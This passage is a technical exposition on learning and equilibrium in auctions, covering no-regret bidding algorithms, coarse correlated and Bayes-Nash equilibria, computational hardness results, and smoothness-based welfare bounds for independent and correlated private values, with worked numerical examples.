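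4. Multiply the weight of each bid by e^(ηu), where *u* is what it would have earned and η is a small step size, and go back to step 2.

In an example first-price auction, Alice values the item at 4, can bid 0, 1, 2 or 3, and loses ties. The weight on each of her bids doubles for every unit of utility, so that the changes are easy to see. Bob bids 1, then 2, then 0. The table lists what each of Alice's bids would have earned.

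| Alice's bid | Bob bids 1 | Bob bids 2 | Bob bids 0 | Total | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 |

In round 1 Alice bids each amount with probability 1/4, and her expected payoff is 0.75. The weights are then 1, 1, 4 and 2, so in round 2 she bids 3 with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. The weights become 1, 1, 4 and 4, and in round 3 her expected payoff is 1.50. Her expected payoffs total 2.50, while always bidding 2 would have earned her 4, so her expected regret is 1.50, an average of 0.50 a round. By round 4 she bids 2 almost half the time.

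Average regret shrinks as the rounds accumulate. Scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1, let *k* be the number of bids, W the sum of the weights and U_t her expected utility in round *t*. Since e^x ≤ 1 + x + x² for *x* up to 1, a round multiplies W by at most 1 + ηU_t + η², which is at most e^(ηU_t + η²). W starts at *k*, so after T rounds

W ≤ k · e^(η ΣU_t + η²T).

W is also at least the weight of the best fixed bid, which is e^(ηG) if that bid would have earned G in total. Taking logarithms gives

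G − ΣU_t ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT,

and the step size η = √(ln k / T) makes the right-hand side 2√(T ln k), provided T is at least ln k. Average regret is therefore at most 2√(ln k / T), whatever the rivals do. With 101 possible bids, it falls below 1% of the largest possible utility after about 185,000 rounds. The random draws add an error that also shrinks like 1/√T.

Step 3 assumes that Alice learns the highest rival bid after each round. If she sees only her own result, variants of the algorithm that estimate the missing utilities still bring her average regret to 0, though more slowly.

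### A plan to obey or a record of play

Fujii objects that a coarse correlated equilibrium is an odd plan to follow, because a bidder must commit to it before she sees her recommendation. In the equilibrium with identical bids, she would want to break that commitment almost every time.

This criticism seems right for a mediator's plan, but D_T is a table of past bids. Nobody recommended those bids, so there is no need to explain why a bidder would keep a commitment to follow them.

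The benchmark for regret is a single fixed bid, so a bidder can have low regret even if she would have earned more by adding a cent to every bid she made. Some algorithms exploit patterns like this in a bidder's history and others may not, so the choice of algorithm affects which coarse correlated equilibria occur in practice.

### The cost of computing Nash and Bayes-Nash equilibria

Computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, even with only two players. Every problem in this class has a solution, but no efficient algorithm is known for the hardest ones. The equilibrium is easy to find when a single item is sold and values are known, because the price is the second-highest value, but finding one can be hard with private values and multiple items.

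Cai and Papadimitriou (2014), in *Simultaneous Bayesian Auctions and Computational Complexity*, showed that finding a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of simultaneous second-price auctions is intractable even when the bidders' valuations are simple. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021) proves that, even with one item, computing an approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a first-price auction is PPAD-complete when values are continuous, bids come from a grid, and bidders may hold different beliefs about one another's values. With discrete values, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) proves that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but computing one is PPAD-complete. By contrast, an efficient algorithm finds a correlated equilibrium of the same auction.

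Equilibria of multi-item auctions can be hard to find even when values are known. Dobzinski and colleagues show that in simultaneous second-price auctions with subadditive bidders, finding a pure equilibrium can require the bidders to exchange exponentially many bits about their valuations, however much computing power they have.

Learning takes little computation partly because the learner doesn't choose which coarse correlated equilibrium results. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved that in many-player games with short descriptions, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium with better welfare than the worst one. It is therefore hard to improve on a general worst-case bound by computing a better equilibrium, although a particular auction may have more structure than the games in their proof.

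A strong welfare guarantee can also make approximate equilibria easier to compute. In *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) show that if the smoothness guarantee approaches 100% of the optimum quickly enough as games get larger, certain no-regret algorithms efficiently reach a state in which almost every player is almost best-responding. A guarantee that stays at 63%, as in the first-price auction, is too weak for the argument.

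### Many items and no-envy learning

With 20 items and 101 possible bids on each, a bidder has about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of bids. The regret bound depends only on the logarithm of this number, so multiplicative weights would need fewer than four million rounds to push average regret below 1%, but no computer can store a weight for every list.

*Learning in Auctions* (Daskalakis and Syrgkanis, 2015) proves that no efficient algorithm guarantees low regret in simultaneous second-price auctions, even for a unit-demand bidder, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm.

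A small example shows why no-regret bidding can be computationally hard. Suppose the items are the nodes of a network in which every node has exactly three links. Alice values any one item at 1 and gains nothing from a second. Each round corresponds to one link. The items at its two ends cost a tiny price *p*, and a rival bids 2 on every other item. If Alice always bids slightly more than *p* on a set S of items, she gets an item in every round whose link touches S, and pays *p* for each item she wins. Adding an item that touches a missed link gains her at least 1 − 3p over a full pass through the links, so the best S touches every link. Each item in S costs her 3p per pass, so she wants the smallest such set. Finding it is NP-hard. An efficient no-regret algorithm would solve this problem, since after enough rounds some of its bids would have to match the best fixed bid.

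Daskalakis and Syrgkanis therefore replace the benchmark. Let r_j be the average, over all rounds, of the highest rival bid on item *j*. A bidder has no envy if for every bundle S

average utility ≥ v_i(S) − (the sum of r_j over the items j in S) − ε,

with ε shrinking to 0 over time. She does about as well as if she had bought her favourite bundle in every round at average prices, which echoes the condition for Walrasian equilibrium. For XOS bidders, no envy is weaker than no regret. If she always bids the additive valuation that gives her exact value for S, she earns at least v_i(S) minus the rival bids on S in every round, so a bidder without regret earns at least that on average.

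In the network example, the average price of every item is above 1, so Alice has no envy even if she never bids, though she could have earned almost 1 a round. The new benchmark is therefore much less demanding, and it is also much easier to meet. For XOS bidders who can find their best bundle at given prices, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis give an efficient algorithm based on past prices with random noise added.

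The welfare bound survives the weaker benchmark. Apply the inequality to each bidder's bundle in an optimal allocation and add up. Total utility is at least Opt minus the average rival bids on those items, minus nε for *n* bidders. If nobody overbids, the rest of the argument is the same as for a single second-price auction and gives

average welfare ≥ Opt/2 − nε/2.

The bidders now reach this guarantee with algorithms that they can actually run.

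### Which coarse correlated equilibria learners reach

First-price auctions have low-revenue coarse correlated equilibria even when bids are discrete. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with bids in whole cents and two bidders who each value the item at 1. Both submit the same bid, which is 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73 with probability 1/4 each. Each bidder has an expected payoff of 0.271. The best fixed deviation is 0.47, which wins half the time and earns 0.265. The seller receives 0.46 on average, less than half the revenue of any correlated equilibrium.

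For every such equilibrium, some no-regret algorithm converges to it. The bidders' programs can follow a fixed schedule of bids that reproduces the equilibrium and switch to an ordinary learning algorithm if anyone departs from it. But the programs must share the schedule in advance, which again raises Fujii's question of why anyone would obey it. It seems more relevant to ask what happens when each bidder runs a standard algorithm independently.

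#### Mean-based learners

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a lemma about mean-based algorithms, such as multiplicative weights with a fixed step size. These algorithms almost never play a bid that would have earned much less in total so far than another bid. The lemma applies to any finite game between two mean-based learners with no regret. If the empirical distribution of play converges, then no bid played in the limit distribution is weakly dominated, meaning that no alternative does at least as well against every bid the rival plays in that distribution and strictly better against at least one of them.

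The four-price example fails this test. Against a rival who bids 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, a bid of 0 earns something only when the rival also bids 0. A bid of 0.01 earns almost twice as much in that case and no less otherwise, so a mean-based learner would stop bidding 0.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the price in general. Let *x* be the larger of the two bidders' lowest bids in the limit, and suppose that *x* is more than two grid steps below the lower value. The bidder with the smaller lowest bid (either one, if they are equal) can at best tie at *x* with that bid. Bidding one step above *x* would win outright whenever the rival bids *x*, and would never earn less against higher bids. Her lowest bid is then weakly dominated, which the lemma rules out. The price therefore never settles more than two steps below the lower value. Kolumbus and Nisan also prove that the bidder with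 the higher value wins with probability approaching 1.

The theorem covers only two bidders and assumes that the record converges. Kolumbus and Nisan conjecture that the convergence assumption is unnecessary for multiplicative weights. In their simulations, bids converged to the second-price outcome both with values 1 and 0.5 and with two values of 1, though very slowly when the values were equal.

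Deng, Hu, Lin and Zheng (2022) drop the assumption in some cases. As Ahunbay and Bichler summarise it, mean-based learners end up bidding a Nash equilibrium when at least three bidders share the highest value. When exactly two share it, play is guaranteed to be close to equilibrium only on average over time.

#### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is another common algorithm, and it is not mean-based. It stores only the current probabilities of the bids. After each round it adds η times what each bid would have earned to that bid's probability, then moves to the nearest probability distribution. In round 1 of Alice's example, with η = 0.1, the probabilities go from 0.25 each to 0.25, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35, and subtracting 0.075 from each makes them add to 1 again. Once a bid's probability reaches 0, the algorithm keeps no record of further losses, so it can return to a bid with a poor overall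 history.

Ahunbay and Bichler show that gradient ascent satisfies conditions beyond low regret. For example, a bidder who uses it cannot gain in the long run by replacing every bid in some chosen set with a random bid from outside the set. They call the distributions that satisfy all such conditions semicoarse correlated equilibria. This set contains the correlated equilibria and is contained in the set of coarse correlated equilibria. If at least three bidders share the highest value in a first-price auction, every outcome in a semicoarse equilibrium is a pure Nash equilibrium in which at least two of these bidders bid their value or one grid step less.

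With two top bidders, the conditions do not determine the outcome. On an even grid of 50 steps, a linear program found a semicoarse equilibrium far from the Nash equilibrium. When Ahunbay and Bichler spaced the bids as squares, so that low bids were closer together, the program assigned almost all the probability to the two highest bids.

Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin (2026), in *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions*, then proved convergence without any condition on the number of top bidders. Values are whole numbers v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ …, and each bidder bids a whole number below her value. The two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent with step sizes that give them no regret, and the others may bid in any way that avoids overbidding. In the long run, average welfare is at least v_1 − 2 and average revenue at least v_2 − 2, so each loses at most two cents if bids are in cents. If v_1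 exceeds v_2 by more than 2, average welfare converges to v_1 and average revenue to v_2.

Their proof uses a function of the bidders' current probabilities that gradient ascent pushes upwards whenever someone uses a certain low bid. Such a function cannot rise for ever, so the low bid must become rare. Repeating the argument for the auction without that bid eliminates the next one. Ahunbay and colleagues had to use cubic functions, because the quadratic ones behind semicoarse equilibrium are too weak with two top bidders. When bidders draw new values for each auction, the evidence for gradient ascent is so far mostly numerical. Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions*, find that evidence weaker when values are nearly certain.

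#### No-swap-regret learners

A bidder has no swap regret if she could not have gained by any rule that replaces each of her bids with another, such as adding a cent to every bid. If all bidders achieve this, the joint distribution of their past bids approaches the set of correlated equilibria, where the price is essentially the second-highest value. This result describes only the limit, and a seller also cares how long convergence takes.

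Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, study first-price auctions with bids on the grid 0, 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. They prove that if no bidder can gain more than ε by a rule that replaces each bid with another, expected revenue is at least v_2 − 3/k − 2εk², where v_2 is the second-highest value. The error in the best earlier arguments grew faster than any power of *k*.

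Their method resembles a smoothness proof with deviations that depend on the bidder's own bid. For each of the two bidders with the highest values, consider every switch from her current bid to a higher bid of at most v_2 − 2/k. They show that for every combination of bids

price + (the sum of the gains from all these switches) ≥ v_2 − 3/k.

For instance, if *k* is 10 and two bidders with value 1 both bid 0, the price is 0 and the gains sum to 0.8, which is more than the required 0.7. Averaged over the record, each kind of switch gains at most ε, and there are at most about 2k² kinds, which gives the revenue bound.

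With k bid steps and the best general no-swap-regret algorithm, revenue comes within about 3/k + ε of v_2 after on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds. For ten steps and ε = 0.05, that is roughly 40 million rounds, or about 11 hours at one auction per millisecond, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a hundred steps it is more than a century. Convergence seems to be much faster in practice. Ipsen and Skoulakis simulated three bidders with values 1, v_2 and 0 on a grid of ten steps, for five values of v_2 from 0 to 1. Average revenue always passed v_2 − 0.1 far sooner than the bound guarantees. When they compared grids of 10, 30 and 50 steps, finer grids eventually produced more revenue but took longer to do so.

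#### Where low-revenue outcomes do occur

In single-item first-price auctions with fixed values, standard learners do not seem to reach the worst coarse correlated equilibria. The long-run play of gradient ascent or no-swap-regret learners cannot match the equilibrium that leaves the seller with 26% of the item's value or the one that loses 37% of the welfare. The same is true of two mean-based learners if their play converges.

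This result can make other guarantees usable. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) studies first-price auctions with reserve prices, below which the seller keeps the item. Good reserve prices raise the welfare guarantee. For additive bidders who maximise value minus payment, for example, the guarantee rises from 0.63 to about 0.82 if each reserve is at least half of the most that the seller could charge. But the proof needs every item to sell, and in a coarse correlated equilibrium some items may not. The paper extends Kolumbus and Nisan's analysis to show that the item sells in the equilibria that regret-minimising bidders reach in a single auction, even if some of those bidders maximise value under a return-on-investment constraint.

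The seller does worse in other formats. Kolumbus and Nisan let two multiplicative-weights learners with values 1 and 0.5 play a second-price auction. The higher-value learner soon bids above 0.5 every time. From then on the other learner always loses, so all its bids earn 0 and its weights stop changing. It keeps bidding across the range from 0 to 0.5, and the winner pays about 0.27 on average instead of 0.50. Welfare is optimal, but the seller loses almost half of the expected revenue.

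They also simulated a first-price auction for two advertising slots, the second worth half as much as the first, between two bidders with equal values. The learners' bids rose and fell almost together, whereas bids in the Nash equilibrium are independent. The seller collected 31% of the welfare, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium. The seller's share fell to 11% when the advertisers also chose strategically what values to report to their own bidding software. One exaggerated its value as much as possible, and the other understated its value a little.

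## Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the extension of bounds to private values

Bidders who repeatedly face the same rivals can learn how to bid without learning their rivals' values. A bidder who enters an auction only once has no past auctions to learn from. She knows her own value and, at best, the probability distribution of the others' values. Harsanyi showed in 1967 and 1968 how to treat this situation as an ordinary game, and his model is now standard for auctions with private values. A smoothness bound proved for known values also holds in this model if the bidders' values are independent, but it can fail badly if they are correlated.

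### Types, priors and bidding rules

In Harsanyi's model, chance first draws a type for each bidder, meaning everything she knows that the others don't. In an auction, her type is her valuation, which is one number if a single item is for sale and a value for every bundle if there are several. Chance draws the types from a distribution called the prior, which all bidders know. Each bidder sees her own type and then bids.

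Under a product prior, bidders' values are independent, so a bidder learns nothing about the others' values from her own. Under a correlated prior she does learn something about them, as when a collector who loves a painting has reason to expect that other collectors may want it too.

A strategy in this game is a bidding rule s_i, which gives bidder *i* a bid, possibly random, for every value she might have. Write s(v) for the bids that result when the values are v, and u_i(b; v_i) for the utility of bidder *i* when her value is v_i and the bids are b. The rules form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if for every bidder *i*, every value v_i and every alternative bid a′

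E[u_i(s(v); v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(a′, s_−i(v_−i); v_i) | v_i],

where the average runs over the others' values given her own, and over any randomness in the bids. She knows the others' rules but not their values.

Known values are the special case of private values in which the prior puts all its probability on one combination of values. Each bidding rule then reduces to a single random bid, and the Bayes-Nash condition becomes the condition for mixed Nash equilibrium.

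A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a larger game, in which each bidder chooses a whole bidding rule before she sees her value and her payoff is the average over the prior. A rule that is best on average must also prescribe a best bid at every value that occurs with positive probability, since otherwise she could improve the rule by changing that bid alone. A bidder in a coarse correlated equilibrium may regret committing to follow her recommendation once she hears it, but a bidding rule already takes into account everything the bidder will learn.

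Feldman, Fu and colleagues (2012), in *Simultaneous Auctions are (almost) Efficient*, use the larger game, in which each bidding rule is a strategy, to show that equilibria exist when values and bids lie on a grid. With 101 possible values and 101 possible bids, a bidder has more than 10²⁰⁰ bidding rules, but the number is finite, so Nash's theorem applies. With continuous values and bids, ties can prevent an equilibrium from existing, and the paper leaves open whether simultaneous auctions with subadditive bidders always have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule.

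The Bayes-Nash price of anarchy for a given prior is the smallest value, over all Bayes-Nash equilibria s, of

E[W(s(v); v)] / E[Opt(v)],

where W is the welfare of the bids s(v) when the values are v. For an auction format, one takes the worst case over priors as well. Roughgarden (2014), in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information*, distinguishes the independent price of anarchy, which allows only product priors, from the correlated one, which allows all priors. Fixed values are a product prior, and product priors are a subset of all priors, so

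mixed Nash with known values ≥ independent ≥ correlated.

### Private values in place of random bids

The all-pay auction with known values of 1 and 1/2 has no pure equilibrium, so the bidders have to randomise. Private values can make randomising unnecessary. Suppose that Alice and Bob each draw a value uniformly between 0 and 1 and see only their own. Then bidding v²/2, where v is the bidder's own value, is an equilibrium.

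To check this, let Bob follow the rule and let Alice, whose value is *v*, bid as if her value were *z*. She wins when Bob's value is below *z*, which has probability *z*, and she pays z²/2 either way. Her expected utility is

vz − z²/2,

which is largest at z = v. Bids above 1/2 cost more and don't win more often. So v²/2 is her best bid, and she has no reason to randomise.

Both bidders use the same increasing rule, so the one with the higher value always wins. Average welfare is 2/3, which is optimal, and half of it goes to the seller. If Alice and Bob instead knew each other's values before bidding, they would play the mixed equilibrium again, where the weaker bidder sometimes wins. When the lower value is a fraction *r* of the higher one, that equilibrium reaches 1 − r/2 + r²/2 of the optimum. Averaged over the draws, this is 11/12, or about 92%, so private information raises welfare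 in this auction.

Bob's bid looks random to Alice, even though he never randomises, because she doesn't know his value. Mixed equilibria with known values are often limits of equilibria in which bidders have private values and don't randomise. In an all-pay auction where Alice's and Bob's values are independent and uniform between 1 and 1 + ε, a bidder with value v bids (v² − 1)/(2ε) in equilibrium, so bids range from 0 to 1 + ε/2. As ε shrinks to 0, the distribution of each bid approaches the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is the mixed equilibrium when both values are known to be 1. Harsanyi proved in 1973 that mixed equilibria of almost all finite games arise in this way.

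### First-price auctions with uniform values

Vickrey worked out the simplest first-price example in 1961, in the paper that began auction theory. Alice and Bob again draw their values uniformly between 0 and 1. Suppose both use the same increasing rule *s*. If Alice has value *v* and bids s(z), she wins with probability *z* and expects (v − s(z))z. For z = v to be her best choice, the derivative with respect to *z* must be 0 there. This means that the derivative of v·s(v) is *v*, so v·s(v) = v²/2 and

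s(v) = v/2.

If Bob bids half his value, his bid is uniform between 0 and 1/2. For a rival with value *v*, a bid of *b* up to 1/2 then wins with probability 2b and earns 2b(v − b) on average. This is largest at b = v/2, so her best response is also to bid half her value. The bidder with the higher value always wins, so this equilibrium is efficient. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the equilibrium is also efficient, and unique, whenever all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution. With *n* bidders and uniform values, each bids (n − 1)/n of her value, so bidders shade their bids less as *n* grows.

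For particular values, these bids are not an equilibrium of the auction in which everyone knows those values. If Alice's value is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.6, they bid 0.40 and 0.30. Alice would rather have bid 0.31, and Bob would rather have bid 0.41. Bayes-Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that a bidder could expect when she knows her own value but not the others'.

#### Unequal bidders

Now let Bob's value be uniform between 0 and 2, while Alice's remains uniform between 0 and 1. Vickrey raised the problem of bidders with different ranges of values in the same paper but did not solve it. Griesmer, Levitan and Shubik solved this case in 1967, and the equilibrium rules are

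Alice: s(v) = (4/(3v)) · (1 − √(1 − 3v²/4)),

Bob: s(v) = (4/(3v)) · (√(1 + 3v²/4) − 1).

They are easier to check in reverse, as the value at which each bidder makes a given bid *b*. This value is 8b/(4 + 3b²) for Alice and 8b/(4 − 3b²) for Bob, and bids run from 0 to 2/3. A bidder who wins with probability P(b) expects (v − b)P(b), and setting the derivative to 0 gives

v = b + P(b)/P′(b).

Alice wins with a bid of *b* if Bob's value is below 8b/(4 − 3b²). His value is uniform on an interval of length 2, so she wins with probability P(b) = 4b/(4 − 3b²). Then P(b)/P′(b) = b(4 − 3b²)/(4 + 3b²), and adding *b* gives 8b/(4 + 3b²), as required. The calculation for Bob is the same with the sign of each 3b² term reversed.

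With a value of 0.9, Alice bids about 0.553, while Bob would bid about 0.397 with the same value. Alice bids more aggressively because she faces the stronger rival, and Bob can shade his bid more. Her bid of 0.553 beats Bob's whenever his value is below about 1.44. If his value is 1.40, for example, he bids 0.544 and loses, and welfare is 0.9 instead of 1.4.

Over all draws, the bidder with the lower value wins one time in twelve. Expected welfare is about 1.063 and expected optimal welfare is 1.083, so the ratio is about 0.981. This ratio compares averages, and individual draws can be much worse. When Alice's value is close to 1 and Bob's is slightly below 2, she can still outbid him, and almost half of the welfare is lost, but such draws are rare enough to have little effect on the average. If the bidders knew each other's values, every pure equilibrium would be efficient, so private information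 lowers welfare here.

#### An equilibrium that still needs random bids

Private values do not always lead to pure play. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, consider a first-price auction in which Alice's value is always 1 and Bob's is uniform between 0 and 1. Alice has no private information that could make her bid unpredictable, so she has to randomise. In the simplest equilibrium, Bob bids 1 − 1/(4v) if his value *v* is above 1/4, and 0 otherwise. A bid of *b* up to 3/4 then wins for Alice with probability 1/(4(1 − b)) and earns her 1/4 on average, whatever *b* is. She draws her bid between 1/2 and 3/4, and the probability that it is at most *b* is

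exp((4b − 3)/(2b − 1)) / (4b − 2),

which makes Bob's rule optimal for him.

With a value of 0.75, Bob bids 2/3 and wins about 55% of the time, although Alice values the item more. Overall he wins a quarter of the time, and expected welfare is about 0.963 of the optimum. Jin and Lu note that this auction has infinitely many equilibria, none of them pure or fully efficient. If Alice's value were 2 instead of 1, she could bid 1 and always win. So a small change in the prior can change the form of the equilibrium, which makes a general bound more useful than a list of solved cases.

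### Deviations that depend on unknown values

The smoothness argument compares each bidder's equilibrium utility with her payoff from a deviation a_i*, which may depend on everyone's values. If the values are private, she may not know which deviation to play.

Suppose a seller offers a red shirt and a blue shirt in simultaneous first-price auctions. Alice wants only one shirt and values the red one at 10 and the blue one at 8. Bob wants only the red one, and his value for it is 1 or 6 with equal probability. A natural deviation for Alice is to bid half her value on the shirt she gets in the optimal allocation and nothing on the other. If Bob's value is 1, the optimal allocation gives her the red shirt, because 10 is more than 8 + 1. If it is 6, she gets the blue one, because 8 + 6 is more than 10. So the deviation is to bid 5 on red or 4 on blue, depending on Bob's value, which only he knows.

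Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira solved this problem in 2008 for simultaneous second-price auctions. Alice draws a value for Bob from the prior and plays the deviation that suits that value. Here she tosses a coin and bids either 5 on red or 4 on blue. She will guess wrong half the time, but her guess has the same distribution as Bob's true value, and his bid does not depend on it.

Roughgarden and Syrgkanis (2018, *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework*) independently showed that this trick works for smooth games in general. Both papers first appeared in 2012. Roughgarden calls such a result an extension theorem because it extends a bound for known values and fixed bids to a wider class of equilibria, with no further work and no loss in the guarantee.

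### The extension theorem step by step

If an auction is (λ, μ)-smooth and the bidders' values are independent, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium has expected welfare of at least λ/μ times the expected optimum. Let v be the true values and b = s(v) the equilibrium bids.

1. **Imagine the others' values.** Bidder *i*, who knows v_i, draws imaginary values w_−i for the others from the prior and plays a_i*(v_i, w_−i). In equilibrium she cannot gain from this, so for every v_i

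   E[u_i(b; v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(a_i*(v_i, w_−i), b_−i; v_i) | v_i].

2. **Rename her own value.** Average both sides over v_i, and on the right-hand side write w_i instead of v_i. Independence matters twice here. Because w_−i has the same distribution whatever her value is, w = (w_i, w_−i) is a complete draw from the prior. And because the others' values, and hence their bids, do not depend on hers, b_−i is independent of w. This gives

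   E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ E[u_i(a_i*(w), b_−i; w_i)].

3. **Fill in the missing bid.** Her payoff from deviating does not depend on the bid that she gave up, so we can add any bid b_i to b_−i on the right-hand side. We let her equilibrium rule choose it, for a value drawn afresh from the prior. Independence matters again, because it ensures that the completed b has the same joint distribution as the real equilibrium bids. For every bidder, the right-hand side now involves the same two independent draws, a combination of values w and a combination of equilibrium bids b.

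4. **Add up and apply smoothness.** Summing over the bidders gives

   Σ E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ E[Σ u_i(a_i*(w), b_−i; w_i)] ≥ λ E[Opt(w)] − μ E[R(b)].

The smoothness inequality applies even though the bids b come from bidders whose values were not w, because it holds for every combination of values and every combination of bids.

5. **Return to the real auction.** Since w has the same distribution as v, E[Opt(w)] is the expected optimal welfare, and E[R(b)] is the expected equilibrium revenue. Adding the revenue to both sides gives

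   E[W] ≥ λ E[Opt] − (μ − 1) E[R].

   The bound of λ/μ follows from this just as it does for known values.

One of these three uses of independence isn't necessary. With correlated values, a bidder could draw w_−i from the distribution of the others' values given her own, and w would still be a draw from the prior. The proof still needs the rivals' bids to be independent of her value and the bidders' bids to be independent of one another.

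For example, in the smoothness proof for the all-pay auction, the bidder with the highest value bids uniformly between 0 and her value, and everyone else bids 0. A bidder with private values doesn't know whether hers is the highest, so she compares it with imaginary values for her rivals. If there are two bidders with uniform values between 0 and 1 and hers is 0.8, the imaginary rival has a lower value 80% of the time. She then bids as the highest bidder, and otherwise she bids 0. Each bidder therefore bids as the highest bidder exactly as often as her value really is the highest. This is enough for the proof, where only one bidder deviates at a time, even though if both deviated at once, both would bid as the highest bidder in a quarter of auctions and neither would in another quarter. The all-pay auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, so every Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values has at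 least half of the optimal welfare, even though the equilibrium has no known closed form for most priors.

This deviation only has to be available to a bidder, and she doesn't have to carry it out. It is available because a Bayes-Nash equilibrium already assumes that bidders know the prior. The seller doesn't need to know the prior, and the guarantee is the same for every product prior.

#### Welfare on the right-hand side

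Step 4 is simple because revenue depends only on the bids. In many other games, and in second-price auctions, the smoothness inequality subtracts a multiple of the welfare instead. The welfare of the bids b depends on whether it is computed with the imaginary values w or with the values of the bidders who made the bids.

Syrgkanis requires smoothness only for one combination of values at a time, as when values are known. This leaves an extra term, the total utility that bidders with values w would get from the bids b. He bounds it by using the equilibrium condition a second time. A bidder with value w_i cannot gain by bidding as though she had some other value. On average, the extra term is therefore at most the equilibrium welfare, which in his model is the sum of the players' utilities.

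This argument requires every bid to be available to a bidder whatever her value. The no-overbidding assumption violates this, since a bidder who values the item at 1 cannot copy a bid of 5. For such cases, Roughgarden uses a stricter definition, in which the inequality must hold for every pair of value combinations, one that determines the deviations and another that could have produced the bids. Simultaneous second-price auctions with submodular bidders satisfy it with λ = μ = 1. The proof subtracts the winning bids, which without overbidding add up to at most the welfare, for any values that allow the bids. When the subtracted term is μ times the welfare, the guarantee is λ/(1 + μ), which gives the bound of 1/2 that Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira had found.

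The extension theorem applies only to bounds proved by smoothness. Bhawalkar and Roughgarden (2011), in *Welfare Guarantees for Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding*, prove that pure equilibria of simultaneous second-price auctions with subadditive bidders and no overbidding reach at least half of the optimal welfare. The theorem does not apply to their proof because its deviations depend on the rivals' bids. They also give a Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values whose welfare falls just short of half, so no extension theorem could carry their bound over to Bayes-Nash equilibria.

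### What correlated values can do

Bhawalkar and Roughgarden also show that the guarantee for simultaneous second-price auctions can fail when bidders' valuations are correlated. Their example has *n* pairs of bidders and n + √n items. A random draw puts √n of the items in a common pool and assigns each remaining item to a different pair as its reserve item. Each pair has a flexible bidder, who values any one item from the pool or the pair's reserve item at 1 and gains nothing from a second item, and a narrow bidder, who wants only the reserve item and values it at n^(−1/4).

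With n = 10,000, the pool has 100 items and the narrow bidders value their reserve items at 0.10. The optimal allocation gives every flexible bidder at least her reserve item, so its welfare is at least 10,000. But a flexible bidder sees 101 items and can't tell which one is her reserve item. To win it, she has to bid at least 0.10 on it, because her partner bids his value. Without overbidding, her bids on any bundle add up to at most 1, so she can bid that much on at most 10 items. Her chance of getting the reserve item is therefore below 10%. In any Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the flexible bidders get at most 100 from the pool and 1,000 from reserve items, and the narrow bidders get at most 1,000. Welfare is therefore at most 2,100, or 21% of the optimum.

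As *n* grows, the share shrinks like n^(−1/4). With 100 million pairs, it is about 2%. All valuations in the example are unit-demand, and for such valuations independence would guarantee half of the optimum.

The proof fails at the step that separates the rivals' bids from a bidder's own value. A flexible bidder who imagines the others' values will nearly always mistake a pool item for her reserve item, since 100 of the 101 candidates belong to the pool. The other flexible bidders want the same pool. In the smoothness proof, the bidders aim at items from one optimal allocation, so no two aim at the same item, and the proof subtracts each price only once. Here almost all of the 10,000 flexible bidders aim at the 100 pool items, about 99 at each, so the sum subtracts the price of each pool item about 99 times.

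The example needs the no-overbidding assumption, which has no role in first-price auctions, where a flexible bidder could bid 0.11 on all 101 items and pay only for those she won. Feldman, Fu and colleagues therefore add a second case that makes such bidding expensive. Suppose *n* is a million, so the pool has 1,000 items, and each reserve item now has two narrow bidders who value it at 0.10 and bid it up to that price. With probability 0.10, however, the narrow bidders value nothing, and each flexible bidder is the only one who wants her 1,001 items. She can't tell the two cases apart. If she bids 0.10 or more on *k* items, then in the second case she wins all of them and pays at least 0.10*k*, although she needs only one. This costs her at least 0.01*k* on average. She never gains more than 1, so *k* can be at most 100, and in the usual case she wins her reserve item less than 10% of the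 time. Welfare is at most about 28% of the optimum, and this share shrinks like n^(−1/6) as *n* grows.

### Deviations that use only the bidder's own value

Some smoothness proofs still work when values are correlated because each bidder's deviation depends only on her own value. In a first-price auction for one item, for example, a bidder can deviate to bidding half her value. Roughgarden and colleagues call an auction smooth with private deviations if the smoothness inequality holds with such deviations a_i*(v_i).

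The proof is then shorter than the one for independent values. For every value v_i, equilibrium gives

E[u_i(b; v_i) | v_i] ≥ E[u_i(a_i*(v_i), b_−i; v_i) | v_i].

Averaging over v_i and summing over the bidders puts the true values v and the bids b that these values produced into the same expression. The smoothness inequality applies to each such pair, so

Σ E[u_i(b; v_i)] ≥ λ E[Opt(v)] − μ E[R(b)],

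and the last step is the same as before. Nobody imagines any values, and nothing needs renaming, so the argument holds for every prior, however correlated.

The random bid behind the 1 − 1/e bound depends only on the bidder's own value, so she can also use it as a deviation when values are private. The proof then considers this deviation for every bidder, instead of only for the one with the highest value. Bidders with lower values get at least 0 utility from it, because they pay nothing when they lose and never more than their value when they win, so the inequality still holds. Every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a single-item first-price auction therefore has at least 63% of the expected optimal welfare under any prior.

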